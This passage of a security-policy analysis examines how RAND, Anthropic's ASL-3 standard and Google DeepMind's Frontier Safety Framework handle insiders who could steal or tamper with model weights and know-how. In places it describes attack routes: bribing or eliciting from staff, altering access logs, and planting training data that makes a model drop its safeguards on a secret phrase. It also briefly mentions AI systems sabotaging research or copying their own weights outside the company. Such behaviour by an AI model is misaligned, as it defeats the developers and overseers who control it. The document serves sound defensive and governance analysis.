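The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort, even though they disagreed widely over human intelligence. Experts can agree that a developer's staff are a weak point but disagree about whether a foreign service would manage to bribe them, threaten them or place an agent among them. The agreement also covers insiders who steal on their own initiative, whom RAND does not score separately.

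All the scores date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors, including social engineering, whose nature they thought could change very rapidly. For social engineering, they cite a 2021 press report of a test in which AI wrote better phishing emails than people did. They marked none of the five human vectors, although software that can write a convincing email might also help a recruiter choose and approach an employee.

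### When the secret is in someone's head

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic know-how in July 2026. They list 44 vectors in the same nine categories and define five security levels for know-how. These levels build on the ones for weights, but a developer can aim for a higher level for its weights than for its know-how if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

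Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven vectors in their human intelligence category. They omit organizationally approved access and add seduction, former employees and elicitation (drawing information out of someone, for example in conversation). Their list also has many more methods of watching, listening and handling devices, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Together, the two categories for physical access and for access to data or networks grow from ten vectors to eighteen, while the four categories of ordinary digital attack shrink from fifteen to ten.

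The experts' ratings for model weights and know-how differ most for less capable attackers. For model weights, all five human methods have the lowest score at OC1 and OC2. For know-how, experts rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible at every tier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name former employees among the risks that even an OC1 attacker can exploit, but they introduce structured exit procedures only at their second level. They too do not strictly match the level of a defence to the feasibility of the attack.

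The two sets of scores measure slightly different things. For weights, the scale represents the probability that an operation succeeds. For know-how, 20 experts judged each method on a two-point scale, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a scale from 1 to 5. If the question was only whether a method was feasible, sixteen of the 20 experts could say yes and produce a high score even if they all thought an attempt would usually fail. The difference between the reports is too large to ignore, but a developer shouldn't subtract one report's scores from the other's.

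Much of the change occurs because people can pass on know-how in conversation. An engineer who takes a bribe for model weights still has to copy them, but he may be able to explain a training technique over dinner. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important insights, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

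An employee's departure also removes less of the risk. A former researcher may rank at the bottom of the scale of attackers once his account is closed, but he still remembers how his team trained the model, which may be everything a competitor wants to know.

An insider also doesn't have to be disloyal to help a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk to be a major risk that technical controls alone can't address. In the 2024 list, such carelessness mostly helps outsiders get a password or find a badly protected server. But outsiders can steal know-how through conversation alone, which is why elicitation belongs under human intelligence.

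Remote attacks are no less important when the target is know-how. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques also exist in code, documents and messages on many employees' devices. This makes know-how easier to steal from both people and machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat ordinary break-ins to laptops and communications as primary threats.

It also matters what the attacker can do with the stolen material. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model immediately, while a training technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group without these might prefer the weights, or sell the technique to a better-equipped buyer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a good technique can be more valuable in some respects than any single model, because a rival developer could use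 it in several generations of its own models.

They also define theft as unauthorised transfer, whatever the thief's credentials, so an engineer who is allowed to use a technique but passes it to a rival clearly counts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they treat insider threats as a distinct category of attack, but none of their nine categories has that name, and no vector specifically covers a current employee who acts unprompted. The same person may also have access to both the weights and the know-how, so a recruiter who has persuaded an engineer to explain a training technique already has leverage over someone who may be able to open the weights.

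## Which insiders Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

RAND designed its third security level, SL3, to stop several kinds of attacker, including a researcher who copies the weights he works with. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard covers many of the same outside attackers, but since May 14, 2025 it has not covered that researcher. Of its own staff, Anthropic commits to stopping only those without access to the systems that process the weights.

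### Attackers in and out of scope

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set a goal of being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights, and listed the attackers it had in mind.

| Attacker | ASL-3 scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | In |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | In |
| Terrorist organisations | In |
| Corporate espionage teams | In |
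| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | In |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights ("basic" insiders) | In |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it ("sophisticated" insiders) | Out |
| Insiders compromised by a state | Out |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Out |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws | Out |

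The outsiders in scope roughly match RAND's OC3 tier, which also includes criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and industrial spies. The way Anthropic divides state attacks also fits RAND's scale, because RAND rates operations rather than organisations. ASL-3 and SL3 differ mainly in how they treat insiders.

Moving an attacker out of scope reduced what Anthropic had to show before it could release a more capable model. Under version 2.2 of the policy, if Anthropic could not show that its safeguards for a model that needed ASL-3 met the standard, it had to restrict the model's release and further scaling. Anthropic had committed in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

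### Access decides who counts as "sophisticated"

Anthropic defines basic insider risk as the risk from someone who "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to the systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Both definitions are based on access rather than skill, so a junior researcher who can request brief access to these systems counts as a sophisticated insider.

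Read literally, the definitions overlap. An engineer who could request access but has not is a basic insider because she doesn't "have" access, and also a sophisticated one because she can request it. Anthropic presumably means to exclude her, since it mentions requests explicitly.

Anthropic has replaced standing access with temporary access that a second person must approve. This gives a dishonest engineer fewer opportunities to steal model weights, but the standard still doesn't cover her as long as she can request access.

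A basic insider has to get past a barrier before he can copy model weights. He might use a colleague's unlocked laptop or find a server that gives his account too many permissions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report on how it implemented the standard, lists such privilege escalation, by attackers with "legitimate but limited access", as one of six attack vectors. An outsider who has broken into an ordinary employee's account is in much the same position. Defences against intruders already inside the network should therefore work against a basic insider too, so covering him adds less to the standard than the phrase "internal employees" suggests.

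RAND's OC3, by contrast, includes insiders only if they have significant access to sensitive resources. At Anthropic, most such people would probably be sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 leaves out. Both frameworks cover some employees, such as an engineer who can read secret training code but cannot reach the weights. ASL-3 also covers insiders who fit none of RAND's tiers, such as a receptionist with a company laptop, but they would find the weights hardest to steal.

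Recruited insiders complicate the picture, because Anthropic sorts some attackers by their access and others by who they work for.

| Who is behind the theft | Insider without access to weight systems | Insider who has access or can request it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | In scope | Out of scope |
| A criminal group or a rival company | In scope | Unclear |
| A state that targets Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope |

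Anthropic promises protection against criminal groups but not against engineers who can open the weights, and its policy has no rule for a criminal group that bribes such an engineer. RAND's experts thought bribery and extortion quite feasible for professional criminals. When Anthropic planned its defences, it did consider attackers who force employees to help them. It lists this under physical attacks, alongside break-ins at its offices, but does not specify whether those employees might include people with access to the weights.

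If the group steals the engineer's password instead, the standard applies more clearly, because it covers organised criminals. Anthropic therefore has to protect her account from outsiders, even though it doesn't promise to protect the weights from her. Some of the same controls will hinder her if she turns dishonest, but she has advantages over outsiders, such as knowing what a normal request looks like and being known to the colleague who approves it.

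### How the exclusion grew

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for ASL-3 security to protect against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. It also called for stronger insider-threat programmes in which more than one person controls sensitive actions. It did not exempt employees with access to weights.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, was the first to list which attackers were in and out of scope. In a footnote, Anthropic promised robust controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An engineer who stole the weights out of resentment was therefore clearly in scope, whatever access they had.

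On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed the footnote in what it called a "minor revision". The company now promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Excluding state-compromised insiders changed little, because the October 2024 text already put state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise" out of scope. Excluding sophisticated insiders was new, because it also put insiders with no state backing out of scope. That change may have affected few employees, but they were the ones best placed to take the weights.

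Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. All its earlier models had been deployed under the weaker ASL-2 standard, so Anthropic never released a model under the October 2024 wording of ASL-3, which still covered the insiders who are hardest to defend against.

The timing has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have found that it could not yet stop an engineer with access and lowered the requirement to match. Or it may have examined the threats closely for the first time because it was about to apply the standard, and concluded that such engineers mattered less than it had thought. Its published reasons concern only the level of risk. Anthropic was applying ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 needed it. This makes the first explanation somewhat less likely, because a company that expected to fall short of the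 standard could have waited until it was required to meet it. However, to wait, Anthropic would have had to show that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, which it had not been able to do.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover a disgruntled engineer who works on the weights. The longer implementation report lists this exclusion, but a reader of the announcement could easily think he was covered. There, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls as aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors", and the engineer acts for no state and is sophisticated by Anthropic's own definition. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it would keep improving its protections against "more sophisticated insider threats", but it did not promise a result.

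### Would the excluded attackers gain from the model?

Anthropic has two separate arguments for its exclusions. One covers states and the ten or so most powerful non-state groups, which Anthropic leaves out because further tests should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This argument depends on marginal harm, the difference between what an attacker could do with the stolen model and without it. The weapons threshold that triggers ASL-3 is about help for people with only basic technical training. A state that already employs weapons scientists would learn little from a model at that level.

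The argument depends on whether the model is capable enough to help a state, which Anthropic can check. The policy has a higher threshold for more capable models that might do so, and it requires stronger security for them. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic determined that the model did not need those stronger protections.

None of this applies to an employee who acts alone. He has no weapons programme, and if he has a science degree and no experience with pathogens, he is the kind of person the threshold describes. He also doesn't have to use the model himself. He could sell the weights to a terrorist organisation, which the standard explicitly covers. Or he could publish them, and then Anthropic could no longer control which attackers had the model.

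Anthropic therefore needed a different argument for the May 2025 amendment. The weapons scenarios that concern it at this level involve many people using a model without safeguards. It considers this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It adds that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they do not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 also applies to models that can automate a junior AI researcher's work. For these models, Anthropic worries mainly about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which requires no theft.

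The emphasis on large numbers makes sense if each attempt to build a weapon is unlikely to succeed. Anthropic describes building one as prone to failure and demanding in knowledge and skill. If *N* people try and each succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successes is *N* × *p*. An engineer who steals the weights for his own use adds one to *N*, which hardly changes that number. If he publishes them, he may add as many people as a jailbreak would. So Anthropic's argument applies to a thief who keeps the weights, but it applies to one who might publish them only if publication is very unlikely.

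Anthropic also cannot recall a published copy of the model, whereas it aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that a jailbreak works for two weeks and a leaked model remains dangerous for two years. If equally many people use each, one leak causes as much exposure as 52 jailbreaks. Theft could then account for a good part of the risk even if it were far rarer than jailbreaks.

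This may overstate the danger. Few people own servers that can hold a model of this size, so a leak might reach fewer users than a jailbreak that works in an ordinary chat window. An employee who publishes the weights also faces prison and the end of their career. But Anthropic justifies the amendment by the small number of capable employees, and doesn't estimate how likely each of them is to steal. A small group can still matter if its members need only one more step to reach the weights.

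### Staff of cloud providers

Customers can also use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres need copies of the weights and whose employees do not work for Anthropic. While version 2.2 was in force, Habryka raised criticisms about the status of these employees on the forum LessWrong. Two Anthropic staff members replied: Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, and a colleague whom the participants call Holden.

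Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. The standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at cloud companies. He wrote that if a senior executive at one of the three providers ordered a theft, that provider's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights. The team could make small changes to the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without too much difficulty.

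Habryka argued that two exclusions in the standard did not excuse Anthropic. He thought the exclusion for about ten powerful non-state groups did not apply because the theft would not require unknown software flaws, and because far more than ten organisations would qualify if Amazon and Google did. He thought the exclusion for sophisticated insiders did not apply because everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

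He did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He said he cared less about this security gap than about whether the policy meant anything.

Clinton replied that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. This is consistent with the implementation report, in which Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders. Habryka then asked whether the weights would be safe even if a provider's executives supported the theft. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

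Clinton's two answers are compatible only if the standard covers some but not all of a cloud provider's staff. Habryka's best guess was that Anthropic counted all employees of cloud providers as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. He called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider".

Holden defended a broad meaning of "insider". He argued that people with authorised access are a natural category, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and because a company already has an interest in keeping the group small and vetting its members. At this level of capability he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think that theft by a cloud company's executives added much to that risk.

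Habryka and Holden also disagreed about the size of the excluded group. Habryka estimated that Holden's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had told him they expected 50 to 100. Holden replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition, and that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

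These numbers matter because Anthropic justified the amendment by the small number of people involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in the group has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 1 percent, and with 2,500 it is about 22 percent. In practice the rate would differ between people, since a technician who can touch a server is much further from a usable copy than an engineer who may open the file. Another commenter argued that if the exclusion applied to a large share of technical staff, Anthropic could hardly claim to be highly protected against organised criminals, who typically hack an insider and use that person's access.

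Later in the exchange, Habryka pointed out that data-centre managers have access to "systems that process model weights", the policy's phrase, whether or not anyone has authorised them to open the weights. Holden said he had understood the phrase to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy used that wording. He accepted that, on his reading, a technician who can reach the machine but has no permission to open the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the standard covers theft by that technician. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

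Whether he was right is a technical question. One participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Someone replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often found ways around such protections. Habryka had also pointed to Anthropic's own paper on running models confidentially, which recommends measures that he said most data centres had not adopted. The participants did not settle the question, and Clinton had said that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

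Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached its definitions of insider risk to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' environments under a separate requirement, so it is hard to read the exclusion as covering executives at other companies. This doesn't mean the weights were in danger. Holden rightly noted that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident. Anthropic can also defend itself against the people it excludes. Its two-person approval rule, for example, is aimed at employees who can request access.

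### What replaced the definitions in 2026

Holden said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. Anthropic instead removed the wording when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, does not list which attackers are in or out of scope for ASL-3, and the two classes of excluded insiders appear only in its record of past changes.

Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels to describe the protections on its existing models. For future models, it considers fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers that argument should address. It promises measures at least as robust as those it introduced for ASL-3. Anthropic therefore no longer has to meet the 2025 definitions, but they remain the clearest public account of what the ASL-3 measures had to achieve. The new text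 does not extend the promise to cover theft by a lone engineer with access to a current model's weights.

The recommendations for the whole industry come closer to covering him. Once a model can help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that theft of the weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This criterion depends on who ends up with the weights, regardless of who took them, so an engineer who published them could cause a developer to fail it just as a criminal group could. Yet the only precautions Anthropic lists here, such as central control over software updates, are against "opportunistic" theft, and they would hardly slow down someone with permission to open the file. Anthropic expects to meet the criterion continuously but offers no guarantee.

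At the next threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Because RAND's levels are cumulative, that would include the SL3 measures against insiders with access. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3's to a wider range of uses.

Anthropic explicitly mentions insiders only at the threshold for automated research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer then be able to show that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer's controls should apply to contractors and employees, up to and including the chief executive.

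This recommendation goes further than the October 2024 footnote and covers more than theft. An employee with powerful internal tools might be able to misuse a model, or secretly modify it, without copying anything. At this stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". For this purpose, it counts both people and AI systems as insiders.

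Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it makes a conditional promise for models that reach the automated research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The strictest protection against insiders would then be close to an obligation, but only while Anthropic was well ahead. If its competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match their overall reduction of risk.

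The same part of the policy is relevant to Habryka's concern about rivals that host Claude. Under the recommendations, developers covered by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google hosts Claude and develops competing models, so such a regime could remove it from the attackers that Anthropic should prepare for.

Among the later 2026 revisions, version 3.4 comes closest to addressing insider risk, but it restricts access to risk reports rather than weights. Anthropic previously shared its complete risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the contents are highly sensitive and the company is growing. Other regular-clearance staff receive minimally redacted versions.

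The policy leaves the details of Anthropic's security to the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports. The roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had planned and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The risk reports must describe the security measures in place for each model they cover, and Anthropic promises to keep to those descriptions or report noteworthy changes. If it changed a control on engineers with access to the weights, that should therefore appear in a risk report even if the policy stayed the same. But Anthropic may redact details that would help an attacker, so the public could learn that a control exists without learning whether it would stop one of those engineers.

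## How Google DeepMind's security levels came to include insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its standard covers. Eleven months later, Google, by contrast, added measures against insiders to the security it recommends for models that could help people build weapons, attack computer systems or manipulate others. Of the three earlier versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the first described limits on the company's own researchers in some detail. The next two recommended a security level for weapons and cyber capabilities that RAND had not designed to counter insiders.

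### From Google's own levels to RAND's

Version 1.0 of Google's framework, published in May 2024, used its own scale of security levels from 0 to 4. It gave a rough RAND equivalent for every level above 0, based on the interim version of RAND's report. The top three levels restricted Google's staff. At Level 2, engineers outside the core research team could no longer access the raw weights alone, except where the business required it. This would have added little protection against theft by a core researcher, because it mainly restricted other staff. Level 3 required developers who kept such access to work on tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. At Level 4, generally no one could access the weights, even with a colleague's approval.

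However, Google did not say in version 1.0 when any of these levels would apply. It listed seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) but left matching them to security levels for later. Readers could not tell, for example, whether engineers would be subject to Level 1 or Level 3 controls once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Google filled this gap in February 2025, when version 2.0 of its framework dropped the company's own scale and recommended a RAND level for each capability (Google DeepMind, 2025). It recommended SL2 for models that significantly help a poorly resourced person cause mass casualties, and for two kinds of help with cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. At the time, Google DeepMind also classed these research capabilities as a form of misuse. The matching was meant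 to show where the strongest protection is needed, according to the version's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025).

SL2 did not lower any earlier recommendation, because Google had not promised Level 1 for any capability. It looks like a step down because even Level 1 in version 1.0 corresponded roughly to the third level of RAND's interim scale. After February 2025, the weapons and cyber capabilities had no counterpart to the limits on one person reaching the weights alone.

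In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google kept level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks and extended it to a new capability, harmful manipulation. It also listed level 2 measures such as access management, physical security, secure model storage and detection of suspected malicious activity. Some of these could catch a dishonest employee, but none was specifically for that. Version 3.1 followed on April 17, 2026, with Security Level 2+ for all three capabilities.

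| Version | Level for weapons and cyber capabilities | Insiders covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None assigned | Some levels limited staff access, but no capability triggered them |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | RAND SL2 | No |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Security level 2, aligned with RAND SL2 | No |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Security Level 2+ | Yes |

### What Google took over with SL2

When Google adopted RAND's goals and principles for SL2, it adopted a threat model without insiders. RAND defines SL2 by the attackers it should stop, and employees who steal are not among them. Google could object to the two entries of "No" on the grounds that it was free to choose its own measures. But that freedom does not change the goal, and RAND's list of concrete measures, which Google did not adopt, contains the logs and access rules that might slow an insider down.

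The gap applied only to some models. Because SL3 is meant to stop insiders, Google's recommendations have covered insider theft of models that accelerate AI research since February 2025. They did not cover insider theft of models that help terrorists make a pathogen until April 2026.

Google's actual protections may have been better than its recommendations. In every version since 2.0, it has noted that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. In version 3.1, it lists background checks among its "baseline controls", which suggests that it was already vetting staff. Since background checks are also one of its examples of a Level 2+ measure, adding that level may have changed Google's practices less than its framework. Still, outsiders reading the earlier versions had no basis for counting on such checks.

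### What Security Level 2+ adds

Level 2+ takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google gives six examples, two of which are expressly about staff: dedicated insider risk teams, and background checks with identity verification for people who have sensitive access. The other four are reviewing training data for signs of tampering, handling untrusted inputs in isolated environments, staging mock attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, and actively hunting for intruders with a response team on call at all hours. Google writes that the added measures "may include" these, so a developer could omit any one of them and still claim the level.

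The review of training data reflects another change in version 3.1, under which Google aims its security measures at unauthorised modification of weights as well as theft. An engineer who could not get terabytes of data out of the building might still be able to alter a model, for example by planting training data that teaches it to drop its safeguards when given a secret phrase.

Google's examples for Level 2+ do not include preventing an employee from accessing the weights alone, a measure it introduces at Level 3. The staff measures at Level 2+ mostly involve vetting employees and detecting suspicious behavior. An engineer who passed the background check and has shown no warning signs may therefore be able to copy a weapons-capable model without anyone's approval.

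RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3, so Google could not take a goal for Level 2+ from RAND. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" insiders, but Google describes its Level 2+ measures only as "designed to address" the risk. This is a weaker standard, since a company that catches only one dishonest engineer in five could arguably meet it.

The framework also doesn't define "insider", so it is unclear whether the term includes contractors or an engineer coerced by a foreign intelligence service. The reference to non-state outsiders might suggest that Google does not expect Level 2+ to stop people recruited by a state. But the mock attacks may imitate advanced persistent threat groups, which are highly capable intruders who often work for states.

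Google gives few reasons for the new level. Its record of changes states only the level's purpose, which is to protect against non-state actors and insiders. The justifications next to each capability are almost the same as in version 3.0, where they supported plain level 2, and they mostly explain why Google does not choose a higher level. A member of GovAI's staff points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google published no press release with this version, though it did with earlier ones. The same commentator considers the change especially valuable now that people increasingly recognise insider threats as a serious risk for frontier AI companies, a reason Google may share but has not published.

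### Which capability calls for which level

| Capability | Level in version 3.1 | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Helping actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats | 2+ | Some of these threats are hard to defend against, but the actors who gain most are unlikely to be OC3-level thieves |
| Greatly assisting high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
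| Systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Accelerating AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, but needs more than the weights to do so |
| Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

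Google's reasoning about cyberattacks and manipulation concerns what happens after a theft. If automated defences can absorb the damage from a leaked hacking model, they can do so whether an engineer or a criminal group leaked it. The thief's identity also doesn't matter for the research capabilities, where the danger lies in what the model makes possible. Google's argument depends on who the thief is only for CBRN threats, and insiders pose a problem for that part of the argument.

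Google wants the whole industry to follow its recommendations, especially those for level 4, which it says the field as a whole "must" adopt. Level 4 might include isolating the weights and strengthening data-centre security, and Google accepts that this level could slow innovation substantially.

Google recommends no numbered security level for the Tracked Capability Levels, the lower thresholds it introduced in version 3.1 for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons assistance, and another covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control. A model that helps with CBRN attacks on a smaller scale therefore doesn't trigger Level 2+. The GovAI commentator complains that Google has not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

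### Would-be bioterrorists and OC3

Google has argued since version 2.0 that the people who would benefit most from a model that could help them make weapons have limited ability to steal one. It first wrote that actors with low resources were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft. In version 3.0 it included actors with medium resources, but claimed only that they were unlikely to pose a threat on the level of "RAND OC3 groups". This was a sensible argument for SL2, since SL3 is meant to stop OC3 attackers. Google kept the argument almost word for word in version 3.1, while adding measures against insiders, whom RAND places in OC3.

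The two positions are consistent if the thief and the user are different people. A small extremist group could not match a crime syndicate's hacking, and RAND's experts gave attackers with so few resources little chance of bribing or extorting an employee. But the group would not need hacking, bribery or extortion if a disgruntled engineer published the weights for his own reasons. Google worries about a "leak" of weapons-capable weights as well as their theft. Google's argument would then apply to people who steal a model for their own use, and Level 2+ would deal with insiders who might pass it on.

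If the possibility of resale justifies protection against insiders, it also justifies protection against crime syndicates, which can steal a model and sell it too. These two groups make up most of OC3. Google does add measures against well-resourced outsiders at Level 2+, but that level then covers nearly the same attackers as SL3, and Google's argument about who benefits from the model no longer explains why it stops there.

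The burden of security measures explains this better. A developer may judge full SL3 protection too burdensome for a weapons-capable model but still take the easier precautions against the same attackers. Vetting a few hundred engineers disrupts research much less than rebuilding the company's tools so that no engineer can open the weights alone. Google mentions harm to innovation in its reasoning about cyberattacks and manipulation, though not about weapons. On this reading, Google aims to stop OC2 attackers reliably and to make theft somewhat harder for OC3 attackers.

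The policy is coherent, but Google's stated argument doesn't support it. Google reasons that people with limited resources are unlikely to be a threat at the OC3 level, but RAND's insiders also have limited resources and are in OC3 because of their access. An engineer with a grievance, no laboratory and permission to read the weights has limited resources and is also one of RAND's OC3 insiders. There may be very few such engineers, but Google would need to argue that separately. Google most likely wrote the passage to justify level 2 and did not revise it when it raised the level.

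### Goals without a checklist

Google has good reasons for adopting RAND's goals without its benchmarks. AI security is changing quickly, and Google expects the measures needed for each level to change substantially. RAND also accepts that the best measures for a particular organisation may differ from those RAND lists.

But RAND's benchmarks, unlike goals alone, help show whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level or has reached the same goal by a slightly different route. An auditor can check whether an engineer needs a colleague's approval to open the weights. It is much harder to tell whether a system would probably stop a dishonest engineer, because few engineers try to steal weights and a successful theft may never be discovered. A company with no known insider thefts in five years could have excellent protection, honest staff or poor detection.

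The goal at Level 3 clearly includes insiders. If Google left out one of RAND's measures against them, such as approval by a second person, a critic could ask what achieves the same result. Level 2+ has neither a RAND goal nor a fixed list of measures, so a critic would have less basis for questioning an omission. Google checks its security with penetration tests (authorized attacks on its systems) and other assessments, but the framework doesn't promise to publish the results.

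### When less than the recommended level is enough

Google may also decide that a model's security is adequate even though it falls below the recommended level. One possible ground is that other developers have already released a similar model with weaker security, so protecting Google's copy would achieve little. This reasoning makes sense for insider theft, since an engineer gains nothing by stealing what anyone can download. A similar-sounding ground is that Google's protection at least matches what other companies apply to comparable models. In that case, the other companies' models may still be secure, and the first theft from any company would give the capability to people who didn't have it before.

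The comparison with rivals could therefore make Level 2+ optional in practice. If every other developer protected its weapons-capable models at SL2, Google could release one without any of the new insider measures and still comply with its framework. If its rivals used the same rule, no company would have to adopt such measures before the others did.

Google's defence is that one company's security achieves little on its own, which it called a collective action problem when it announced version 2.0. Suppose four companies hold equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34 percent. That falls to about 31 percent if Google alone halves its risk, and to about 19 percent if all four companies do. Google is right that joint action would be far more effective,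 though acting alone still helps.

Earlier versions contained a stronger response to missing safeguards. Under version 1.0, if a model reached a warning threshold before adequate protections were ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or add procedures to keep the model from reaching a critical capability level unprotected. Version 2.0 said only that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a pause and instead set out the conditions for accepting a risk.

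The framework has also become less clear about who makes these decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but Version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function". The GovAI commentator criticises Google for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. If a security team thinks a particular model needs Level 2+ and its managers think SL2 is adequate, the team therefore has no published procedure to rely on.

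### Misuse by employees who steal nothing

An insider can also misuse a model without taking it. For example, a researcher with permission to use an unreleased model at work could ask it for help with a pathogen, and controls on copying weights would not detect this. In version 3.1, Google addresses such misuse separately from theft. Google says it monitors for future risks of this kind, but that its baseline controls, "such as background checks and access restrictions", deal effectively with them for now. It considers further measures unnecessary at this stage.

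Google's assessment of safeguards against misuse would not cover her either. Google requires that assessment for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation before it releases a model to outsiders, but explicitly not before it uses the model internally. Version 3.0 had already limited the requirement to outside releases. In version 1.0, Google had envisaged some protection against internal misuse at its stricter safeguard levels, such as automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments. Google now checks internal use only for risks from AI research and from models that act against their developers' intentions.

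Misuse is arguably the smaller problem, because Google can cut off a researcher's access as soon as it notices but could not recall a stolen copy. But many more employees can use an internal model than can read its weights, and restricting access doesn't stop those who legitimately have it. A background check can't reveal an intention that an employee forms two years after being hired. Google says its assessment supports the baseline controls, but it publishes only that conclusion, not the number of people who can use such models or any tests of what they could do.

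Google's security levels are also meant to protect against a model that copies its own weights to a computer outside the company. Google mentions this risk when discussing AI research capabilities, for which it recommends levels 3 and 4. It acknowledges that RAND's framework was "not specifically designed to address this case" but says it uses the framework because nothing more useful exists. Limits on outgoing data could work against a model as well as an engineer, but background checks would help only against the engineer.

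## Technical limits on what an authorised person can take

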